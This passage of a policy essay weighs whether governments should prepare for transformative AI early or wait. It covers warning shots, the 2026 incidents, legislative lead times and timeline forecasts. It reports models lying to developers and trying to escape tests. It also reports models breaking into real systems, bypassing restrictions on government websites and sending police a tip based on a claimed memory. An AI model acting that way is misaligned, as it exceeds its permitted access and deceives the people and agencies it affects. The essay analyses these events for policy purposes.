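Governments caught up even faster in replacing lost income in 2020. The United States declared a national emergency on 13 March, and two weeks later Congress approved payments of up to $1,200 for most adults and an extra $600 a week for the unemployed. Britain announced on 20 March that it would pay 80 percent of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, up to £2,500 a month, and opened the scheme to claims a month later. American unemployment rose to almost 15 percent that April, but the Census Bureau's supplemental poverty measure, which counts government benefits, fell by 2.6 percentage points over the year, to 9.1 percent.

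This is the best evidence that governments can improvise, but they did so using systems that already existed. Britain's tax office had received employers' payroll data every month for years, and the American tax office already had many households' bank details. The results were poor where the systems were poor. Many American states ran unemployment systems too old to calculate a percentage of each person's wages, so Congress chose a flat $600, and more than two-thirds of eligible workers could receive more than they had earned. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic. Wood and colleagues also blame part of the later inflation on creating money while the economy was producing less.

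The emergency was also temporary. Governments borrowed to replace wages for months, expecting most people to return to work. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, a government could still send the first payments within weeks, but it would need a new source of revenue to continue them for decades.

Aviation is the usual example of safety built up after accidents. In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board, and in 1958 Congress created a single federal agency for air safety. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares credit detailed crash investigations with keeping fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. They also praise NASA. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, the agency found the probable causes and went on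 to land six crews on the Moon.

They use both cases to argue that AI companies could not do the same. Engineers understood every component of the Apollo spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe. When a model misbehaves, its developers mostly retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. This difference is real but does not apply to every AI accident. When Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, it traced part of the problem to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. Investigators can find and correct such mistakes even if nobody can explain why the model behaved as it did.

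Learning from accidents also requires survivors and some time before the next accident. The lessons from the accident over the Grand Canyon came too late for its passengers. Similarly, China made it a crime to implant gene-edited human embryos only after a scientist announced in 2018 that he had produced the first genetically edited babies. The law may deter others, but the children will live with the changes and may pass them on.

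### Hoping for a wake-up call

Many people who accept that governments are unprepared expect an alarming event to make them act in time. One precedent is Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Within a year, Congress had created NASA and voted large sums for science education. Experts learned little about Soviet rocketry from the launch, but it changed what politicians were willing to fund.

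Anton Leicht, whose critique of Europe's AI Act is discussed above, thinks it is risky to count on this. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, he expects labour disruption in particular to arrive without a shock. Consulting and software firms would hire slightly fewer graduates each year, and new companies would create slightly fewer jobs. No single month would be bad enough to make headlines, and no region would empty out as some did in the nineteenth century. By the time the people who had lost their prospects were numerous enough to form a political force, the displacement that policy should have prevented would already have happened.

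This fits the decline among young workers on Brynjolfsson's dashboard. But Leicht may underestimate how early politicians respond to fear of job losses. Newsom, for example, signed California's law on AI layoffs under pressure from unions. Organised workers may not need a crisis to prompt them to act, but unions don't represent graduates who have not yet been hired.

For catastrophic risks, Leicht gives three further reasons for doubt. Safeguards may stop amateurs from doing small-scale harm with AI, so that the first successful attack comes from a determined group and is very large. People may not notice that AI was involved, because an attack by hackers with AI looks much like one by unusually skilled hackers without it. And the first event to alarm the public may involve a different risk, such as a faked video that causes a stock market panic. Politicians would then take positions and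 write laws about fake videos, and would already be committed to those positions when the next event happened. He compares this to France in the 1930s, which saw the German threat but built border fortifications suited to the previous war.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the more basic objection that the signs will always be ambiguous. Models have already lied to their developers and tried to escape from test systems. In 2010, people thought such behavior would make the world take notice. But it happened only occasionally and in contrived experiments, so there was always an innocent explanation, and the public got used to it. They expect each later attempt to be only slightly more alarming than the last. As they put it, an AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Any disaster that people survive will come from a weaker system, and companies could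 then argue that the world needs more capable AI to defend itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even a clear disaster would lead to the right response. COVID-19 killed millions, and some experts thought it might have come from a laboratory, yet most countries did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They conclude that a shock mainly helps people who have a plan ready.

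Part of this argument depends on AI becoming dangerous suddenly. If abilities grow gradually, some systems should be strong enough to do serious damage but too weak to avoid defeat, and their failures would be hard to explain away. It is also hard to say what evidence would count against the argument, since under it ambiguous signs and an absence of signs would both count as reasons to act now. Preparing a response in advance is sound advice either way.

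### The incidents of 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that the world had met the signs so far with "a collective shrug". More signs came the next year. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 July 2026 that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had made a similar disclosure.

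Within a week the White House met the leading companies to discuss how the government would test new models before release. The testing framework came from an executive order of 2 June, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), so the July disclosures cannot have caused it, though *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) presents the meeting as a sequel to the incidents. Companies may submit a model up to 30 days before release but are not required to. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government planned to keep the details from the public, so voters would be unable to judge whether the tests were any good.

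A second executive order and an agreement with the industry followed on 29 September. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Days later President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Though it also supervises safety, its declared purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026).

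On 9 October Anthropic reported further incidents in which its models had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have, and bypassed restrictions on public data. Some of these incidents involved the websites of federal, state and local agencies. One model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". Anthropic said the effects were minimal, and it restricted its models' internet access during some tests. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the White House responded by directing AI companies to secure their systems.

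Leicht expects near misses to have very little political effect, but these made national news and drew a response from the White House. The federal response, however, consisted of executive orders, voluntary agreements, a new unit and instructions to companies. None of these is an act of Congress, and a later president could revoke the orders. California came closer to changing the law, with Newsom's September order and the steps towards mandatory safety standards that followed.

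The few months since the incidents of 2026 are a short time in which to judge whether a warning leads to binding law. Congress took two years to act after the Grand Canyon collision, and nobody died in the 2026 incidents. Still, the response so far counts against the hope that a warning will produce binding law quickly, which a government would need if the next event came within a year and did serious damage.

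### Rules written in a panic

Some people add that late rules are worse because legislators write them in a panic. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, predicts that the most important decisions will come after AI reaches human-level ability and before it goes far beyond. By then, many professionals may have lost their jobs to AI, countries with advanced AI may be at odds with those without it, and officials may be unable to keep up. Voters would be ready for drastic measures, and he thinks some of these could be disastrous, including a hasty nationalisation that permanently concentrated power. But he also thinks that most detailed policy for superintelligence written today would miss the point, so he would prepare the conditions for good decisions, for instance by reducing the shock to workers and helping officials understand AI.

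The British response to COVID-19 gives this view some support. The Inquiry found that when the first lockdown began, the United Kingdom's four governments had no strategy for ending it and had not properly examined how closing schools would affect children. Urgency also affected what officials told the public. Wood and colleagues quote government advisers who wanted to raise the "perceived level of personal threat" among people they considered complacent, using "hard hitting emotional messaging".

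A better-studied case is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The Senate approved the final version 99 to 0. The law professor Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that Congress had adopted corporate governance rules that existing research suggested would not work. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan were less critical in their 2014 review of research on the Act. They found that companies' financial reports seemed to have improved, though it was hard to prove that the Act was the cause or that its benefits exceeded its costs.

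Other emergency laws have lasted because they were useful. In the autumn of 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 Americans. The following June, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. It could act so quickly partly because it had been debating a new drug law since 1933. The deaths persuaded enough legislators to vote for the bill and gave them a reason to strengthen it.

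Nobody has systematically compared laws passed after disasters with laws passed in calm periods, and a fair comparison would have to include the failures of calm legislators. Legislators wrote Colorado's first AI law and set the start dates in Europe's AI Act without an emergency, and they had to revise both. A late law also need not be written in panic. For example, Ball preferred California's SB 53 to the bill that Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. So the claim is most plausible where a government has done no work before the shock.

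If a late response depends on a draft prepared in advance, it matters who prepares it. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. The bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Safety advocates complained that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The critics had time to object because there was no emergency. In the week after a disaster, Congress might have passed whatever draft was available.

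## How timelines and lead times change the answer

A lawyer can draft a bill in weeks, but a government may need years to recruit the people who would enforce it. Whether a timeline is short or long for a given measure therefore depends on that measure's lead time.

### How long governments take

Lead times vary enormously, even among recent cases:

| What the government built | Start | In working order | Time taken |
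|---|---|---|---|
| Statute: California's SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | In force, January 2026 | 1 year |
| Statute: Britain's Online Safety Act | White paper, April 2019 | First main duties enforceable, March 2025 | Almost 6 years |
| Statute: the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses | Draft, April 2021 | Due in December 2027 | More than 6½ years |
| Agency: the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Law signed, July 2010 | Opened, July 2011 | 1 year |
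| Testing institute: Britain's AI Safety Institute | Funding announced, April 2023 | First test results published, May 2024 | 13 months |
| Benefit system: Britain's Universal Credit | White paper, November 2010 | Still moving people off the old benefits in 2025 | More than 14 years |

California's one-year figure somewhat understates the time it needed, because legislators had already spent much of 2024 arguing about SB 1047. The British institute was set up quickly because it needed no new law. It began as a task force inside a government department and tests models by agreement with the companies, so it cannot force them to hand over a model. The American bureau took over staff and powers from existing regulators, but its main mortgage rules took effect only three and a half years after Congress created it. The British government had planned to finish Universal Credit, which merges six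 benefits into one, by 2017.

Six cases are too few to average, and choosing different cases would change the figures. But these six suggest that Korinek's warning against improvising institutions applies most strongly to benefit reform and least to testing.

After a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) gives the same deadline, which is slightly less time than Britain needed to publish its first test results. The UN's own news report, carried in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), quotes a more modest request to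 "begin discussions", which states could easily do in a year.

Past treaties suggest that how long a framework takes depends on what it contains. Countries began formal talks on protecting the ozone layer in 1982, agreed to limit the chemicals that damage it in September 1987, and brought the limits into force in January 1989. But after the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, they adopted a convention within five months on reporting nuclear accidents that might affect other countries, and it took effect a month later. Guterres wants openness about serious AI incidents and near misses, which is similar to what the Chernobyl convention requires. He also wants shared safeguards and independent evaluation of advanced models, which would intrude much further on companies and their governments.

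Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres wants countries to use the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance that the UN has already set up. But 111 of the countries at the first dialogue, in July, had never taken part in any discussion of AI. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to hold states to the deadline.

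### An illustration with a five-year lead time

Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it has not arrived already, and that a government needs five years to prepare. If the median arrival is m years away, the chance that it has not arrived after t years is 2^(−t/m). With a median of ten years, the chance that it has not arrived after five is 2^(−0.5), or 70.7 percent. A government that starts today therefore has a 29.3 percent chance of not being ready when it arrives.

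| Median arrival | Chance of arrival each year | Caught unready if the government starts today | Added by waiting one more year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 96.9% | 1.6 points |
| 3 years | 20.6% | 68.5% | 6.5 points |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 29.3% | 4.7 points |
| 30 years | 2.3% | 10.9% | 2.0 points |

The last column rises and then falls because starting a year earlier matters only if AI arrives during the sixth year, when a government that started today would be ready and one that started a year later would not. AI is unlikely to arrive in that year if the median is one year, because it will probably come much earlier, or if the median is thirty years, because it will probably come much later. The gain from starting now is greatest, at 6.7 points, when the median is about 3.8 years. For a reform that takes ten years, the gain peaks at a median of about 7.3 years.

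Legislators don't have to decide which witness is right. If they give equal weight to the witnesses who expected transformative AI in three, ten and thirty years, another year of waiting adds 4.4 points, almost the same as if they believed only the one who expected it in ten.

The last column also measures the expected loss from waiting a year. With a ten-year median, that loss is 4.7 if being ready would prevent damage worth 100. The delay makes sense only if what the government learns that year, plus what it saves by starting later, is worth more than 4.7.

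A constant yearly chance is a simplification. Someone certain that AI will arrive in exactly eight years could wait three years without losing anything, but would then have to start at once. The figures in the last two columns also depend on AI eventually arriving. If there is a 40 percent chance that it never does, they all fall by 40 percent. Finally, a half-built institution counts as useless in the illustration, although an agency with half its staff can probably do some testing.

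### Why very short timelines favour quick measures

The illustration suggests that people who expect transformative AI very soon should want governments to do less of some things, though they often want more of everything. If the median forecast is that transformative AI arrives in one year, an institution that takes five years to build has only a 3 percent chance of being ready in time. Even if it worked perfectly, it would have to prevent damage worth 32 times its cost to break even.

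If the median forecast puts transformative AI one year away, a measure that takes one year has a 50 percent chance of being ready in time. Starting it a year late lowers that chance by 25 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for an institution that takes five years to build. With a thirty-year median, the same delay lowers the two chances by almost the same amount, 2.2 and 2.0 points, so a government can choose between a quick measure and a slow one on their merits.

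Quick measures mostly use powers and organisations that already exist. Congress could demand documents from AI companies, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses the idea because it would let legislators see what Anthropic knows about how fast its models are improving. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A government could also move staff into an existing testing team, or warn hospitals and banks about a new kind of cyberattack.

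Such warnings would leave some time to act. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best model anyone can download scores about as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a dangerous hacking ability that first appears in a closed model will appear in a model anyone can download about half a year later. That is enough time to fix many known software flaws, but far too little to pass a typical statute.

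A government can also try to gain time by slowing AI down. Guterres said that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety", which would require faster institutions, slower AI or both. In the illustration, a pause that delays AI's arrival by a year ensures that a measure with a one-year lead time is ready. But when the median timeline is one year, the same pause raises the chance that an institution with a five-year lead time is ready only from 3 to 6 percent. A short pause therefore helps most when a government already has quick measures to take. A pause also takes time to arrange. Companies could agree to one within weeks if they wanted to, but a treaty might take as long as the ozone agreement did.

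There are two reasons not to give up on slow institutions. Quick measures are often the easiest to abuse or revoke, since many are executive orders or private agreements. Transformative change would also take time, so an unemployment system that arrives late can still help people who are out of work. But a testing agency that arrives late cannot recall a released model, so short timelines weaken the case for slow institutions most where the harm is permanent.

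### Where timelines stand

The most important recent evidence concerns whether AI is speeding up its own development. A METR team studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

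The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Well-defined tasks may also be a poor guide to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic said the evidence could speed up other developers. Legislators are therefore in the position Bengio and colleagues describe, where companies hold much of the evidence that would settle when to act.

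For forecasting timelines, the cause of an acceleration in AI progress matters as much as its size. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up on three of four measures since 2023 and links this to reasoning models, which improve two to three times as fast as other models. A better method can produce a one-time increase in the rate of progress, but if AI is doing the research, each improvement may help produce the next, and timelines could shorten very quickly.

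Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, differs from METR in finding "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in Google DeepMind's own work, where AI is automating some parts of the research but humans remain involved. Both findings could be true. The companies may use AI differently, and METR measured how fast models improve at certain tasks, while Google considered the whole research process. Google was also assessing itself, whereas METR is independent but could not publish its best evidence. Together, the findings make it hard to say that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

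Forecasters have still reacted strongly. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, is best known for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development within about two years. Its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without it. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In the illustration, that range corresponds to a median of nine to 22 months, so an institution that takes five years to prepare would have a 1 to 15 percent chance of being ready. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

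The group's forecasts have changed a lot in a few months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) explained why Kokotajlo had brought forward his median date for automating programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported little change. At that time, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as the group now infers from METR's report.

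The group has also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable targets had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Their record suggests that their dates could move by a year or more again. A legislature that redesigned a five-year project after each update would struggle to finish it.

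Better measurement may not settle the matter. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, which is a problem for trigger rules too. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR considers it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company's models had already crossed this threshold by 15 July, but it published that judgement almost four months later. If the median forecast for transformative AI is one year away, the chance that it arrives in a period that long is about one in five.

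### Capability and its spread

This evidence concerns what AI can do, but society changes only when people use it. The delay between the two hardly matters for criminal misuse, so a government that fears an AI-assisted pathogen should measure its lead time against the date when the ability first appears, or an earlier date if thieves might steal the model. A government that fears mass unemployment has longer, because employers must first reorganise their work.

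Even a strong model may not be able to do a whole job. In October, Epoch tested whether six AI models could automate the organisation by giving them 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart concluded "not yet". Epoch's staff know a lot about AI and face few of the contracts and regulations that slow a hospital, so other employers will probably take longer to automate their work.

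Economists expect a long delay between AI becoming capable and its spread through the economy. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) describes a survey by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, several universities and the Forecasting Research Institute. The average economist gave a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030, meaning that AI could at least do work on its own that would take a skilled person days. Yet their median forecast for American growth to 2030 was only 2.5 percent a year. They reasoned that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to show up in productivity figures, because businesses had to redesign their work and build new infrastructure.

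The surveyed economists also made forecasts for a world in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5 percent a year. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62 to 55 percent, and attributed about half of the fall, or 10 million workers, to AI. But their forecasts of that share varied widely, from 45.5 percent at the tenth percentile to 61 percent at the ninetieth.

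These forecasts may be too cautious. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have anchored participants' answers to the past, and it closed in February, months before METR began its work at Anthropic. But new evidence about capability might change the economists' minds less than one would expect. The researchers found that the economists disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different beliefs about how a given level of AI would affect the economy, and much less because they had different beliefs about how soon it would arrive.

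Waiting may do almost no harm if AI takes years to spread after it becomes capable of transforming the labour market. Suppose the median estimate for that capability is three years away and benefit reform takes five years. If AI transforms the labour market as soon as it can, a government that starts reform today has a 68.5 percent chance of being unready. If the transformation comes two years after the capability, the chance falls to 50 percent. If it comes five years after, the government can start reform once the capability exists and still be ready in time.

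*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly suggests that workforce policy can respond to observed effects on the labour market. This is reasonable if AI takes longer to spread than policy takes to reform, but Universal Credit has taken longer to introduce than many forecasts allow for the whole transformation by AI. In the survey, 62.3 percent of economists supported paying workers displaced by automation 75 percent of their former salary for up to 18 months. The old state computers that limited what Congress could do in 2020 would not be able to handle such payments, but states could replace any that remain without taking a view on AI.

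AI may spread faster than electricity did. Factories had to rewire buildings and replace machines, while many offices can start using a new model through software they already have. AI may also do some of the reorganising that once took managers years. Nobody knows how much these differences will speed up adoption, so a government should track how employers use AI at least as closely as it tracks benchmark scores.

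### Which measures suit which timeline

The table matches the five kinds of preparation to capability timelines. The percentages, taken from the illustration, are the chances that a measure started now would be ready in time.

| Median arrival | One-year measure ready | Five-year institution ready | Preparation favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 year | 50% | 3% | Compulsory disclosure under existing powers, more staff for existing testers, emergency payments through existing systems, and a pause if the danger would be permanent |
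| About 3 years | 79% | 31% | The same, plus narrow trigger rules and an immediate start on new agencies |
| About 10 years | 93% | 71% | Capacity building, trigger rules and benefit reform, with detailed binding rules left until later |
| About 30 years | 98% | 89% | Gathering information, and reforms that would be worth having without AI |

For job losses, the right row is the expected time until AI has the capability plus the expected time for it to spread. Someone who expects the capability in three years and the disruption seven years later should use the ten-year row for benefits and the three-year row for pathogens.

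Improving what already works, such as by hiring more testers for an existing institute, does well in every row, and so does monitoring. Xavier wants public bodies to track, among other things, how long AI systems can work without human help, so that they notice when new kinds of harm become plausible.

Some people on each side of the debate would have reason to change their minds if their timelines changed. Korinek's argument depends on institutions taking longer to build than AI will allow. If he came to expect transformative AI in thirty years, a year's delay would make a difference of only about two points, and he could accept a good deal of waiting. Agrawal could not accept that much waiting, because he thinks today's institutions are unsuitable however slowly AI comes. Someone who fears extinction might also stay almost as worried, because a thirty-year median still means a 2.3 percent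 chance of arrival every year.

Ball's guess of 2029 to 2035 leaves him some time to learn before choosing rules. If his median were one year away, he would have almost none. He changed his position on California's law when models gained a new ability, so he might well accept compulsory disclosure or a narrow trigger rule. He would still have grounds to oppose detailed regulation, because less time would not improve legislators' guesses.

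Cochrane's position on jobs depends on how fast AI spreads, so a forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 gives him no reason to abandon it. He would have reason to if there were evidence that employers were replacing workers faster than new jobs appeared. Kapoor and colleagues would also have to reconsider their position if hospitals and companies began adopting AI as fast as it improved.

Winter and Bullock propose building capacity first, which suits median forecasts of roughly three to fifteen years until transformative AI. If the median were thirty years, "almost unlimited" spending would be hard to defend, because an agency founded now would spend decades testing machines unlike the ones it was meant for. If it were one year, most of what they propose would come too late. They would then have to reconsider the slowdowns they now regard as politically unrealistic, or accept that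 transformative AI will probably arrive before governments are ready.

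## How democracies under-prepare and overreact

Politicians who want to win the next election will decide whether to act on Winter and Bullock's advice, or anyone else's in this debate. Advisers have a reason to press for somewhat more preparation than they otherwise would if elections reliably push governments to do too little in advance, and for less if elections push governments towards panic. Researchers have found evidence of both tendencies, mostly by studying natural disasters and health scares.

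### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared how American counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending there in the three years before each election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection and firefighter training. They compared each county with itself over time, so lasting differences between counties can't explain the results.

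Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded spending on disaster relief, but they detected no reward for spending on preparedness. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a head, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness was much better value. They estimated that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage in a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in total, after discounting later savings and allowing for the work to deteriorate. Over the two decades they studied, the federal government spent about $16 on relief for every dollar on preparedness.

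The $15 estimate is imprecise. Given the margin of error, the saving in one cycle could be anywhere from under $2 to about $13, though even the low figure would cover the money spent. Healy and Malhotra also point out that $15 is an average, and that the next project would probably save less if governments had already chosen the most urgent ones.

Relief payments to individuals won votes, but relief spending on shared needs, such as clearing debris, did not. Spending in the last year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years, so voters weren't simply forgetting earlier spending. They seem to have rewarded money that reached them personally. If they treat AI the same way, a politician will get more credit for sending cheques to displaced workers than for founding an agency to test models.

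That credit can last for years. After floods in Germany in 2002, the governing party gained 7 percentage points in the affected areas, according to *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* About a quarter of the gain remained at the 2005 election, and none by 2009.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. They surveyed almost 3,000 Americans in 2021 and about 2,100 more in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor about 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

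People may say such things in surveys because they sound wise, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 82 percent of the state referendums that legislatures had called solely on preparing for natural disasters, compared with about 75 percent of legislative referendums in general. Only 11 of the referendums were solely on disaster preparation, and some of those followed a recent disaster.

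Both studies could be right, because the survey told people what each governor had done, whereas few real voters know what their government spends on flood maps. Politicians may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* describes research showing that legislators typically think voters care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. Legislators who expect no credit for prevention have little reason to publicise it, so voters don't hear about it. On this account, governments under-prepare because voters rarely see the work, which is easier to change than voter indifference.

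### Fear and probability

Voters who can vividly picture a danger may demand too much protection from it. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argued that people with strong emotions about a bad outcome focus on how bad it would be and too little on how likely it is. In one experiment he describes, people said what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of getting a painful but harmless electric shock. The median offer to avoid losing the money rose from $1 at a 1 percent chance to $18 at a 99 percent chance, while the offer to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, similarly report that when they vividly described the cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water, people offered about as much to remove a small risk as to remove one ten times larger.

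Overreaction can make people do dangerous things for the sake of safety. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year.

The same habit can lead people to ignore risks. Sunstein cites insurance research in which people treated a risk below some threshold as zero and would pay almost nothing to cover it, but paid far more than the expected loss to cover a risk above the threshold. The share of people with earthquake insurance rises just after an earthquake, then declines steadily as memories fade. Legislators who behaved this way would spend very little on guarding against AI's dangers until something frightened them, and then spend too much.

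Fear also spreads from person to person. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit called the availability heuristic. Suppose a few people say that a chemical is dangerous. Others know little about it and believe them, which is often sensible. Some have doubts but keep quiet to avoid disapproval. As more people repeat the warning, examples come to mind more easily and the danger seems more likely, so still more people repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe this process in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* and call it an availability cascade.

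One of their cases is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In February 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* warned that it could give children cancer. Some schools stopped serving apples, and growers lost a lot of money. Within months the manufacturer withdrew Alar from use on food, while scientists still disagreed about how large the risk was.

Kuran and Sunstein accept that activists, companies and officials who try to start a cascade often do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem. To limit the harm from mistaken cascades, they would give civil servants more protection from sudden public demands and set up a public database of what scientists know about each risk. The database is easy to accept, but protecting officials from the public is harder for a democracy to accept and would do harm if the public were right. A cascade could also spread the belief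 that a real danger is a hoax.

The charge of probability neglect is less convincing against people who worry about AI than against people who worry about shark attacks. Sunstein concedes that it may make sense to focus on the worst case when nobody can assign a probability to a danger. The risk that AI researchers estimated in the survey above, 5 or 10 percent, is also far larger than the risks that people in the insurance studies failed to tell apart.

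The disaster studies and the work on fear are consistent if the direction of the error depends on timing. Democracies tend to do too little while a danger is hard to picture. Soon after an alarming event, they are liable to do too much or the wrong thing, as with some of the rules that legislators have written in a panic. Advisers could help reduce both errors by pressing for testing and planning in quiet years, and for an expiry date or a compulsory second vote on any binding rule that a legislature passes in the first months after a shock. None of these studies compares democracies with dictatorships, so the pattern may apply to governments in general.

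### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976, a new flu virus spread among soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One soldier died, and blood tests suggested that more than 200 had caught the virus, which seemed to be related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Nobody knew how likely another pandemic was, but manufacturers needed months to make enough vaccine for the autumn. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

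The pandemic never came. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. Doctors then reported that some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and the government suspended the programme in December. Researchers later estimated the extra risk at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated. That risk would have been small compared with the danger of a severe pandemic, but it was hard to defend without one.

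Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the next administration, concluded in 1978 that officials had decided more in March than they had to. The government needed to order the vaccine then, but it could have stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread. Officials had objected that influenza might spread faster than nurses could vaccinate people. This was a serious argument in the spring but a weaker one by October, after the Southern Hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak. Ordering the vaccine built capacity, and an outbreak anywhere in the world could have been the trigger for using it.

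The director of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job over the programme. Its effect on public trust is harder to establish. People still cite it as a reason to distrust vaccines, but the share of American children vaccinated before starting school rose above 90 percent within a few years, partly because state laws required it. When a different swine flu caused a real pandemic in 2009, about a quarter of Americans accepted the vaccine, a slightly larger share than in 1976. More might have accepted it without the earlier programme, but these figures are not evidence that one false alarm destroyed confidence for a generation.

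### The year 2000 problem

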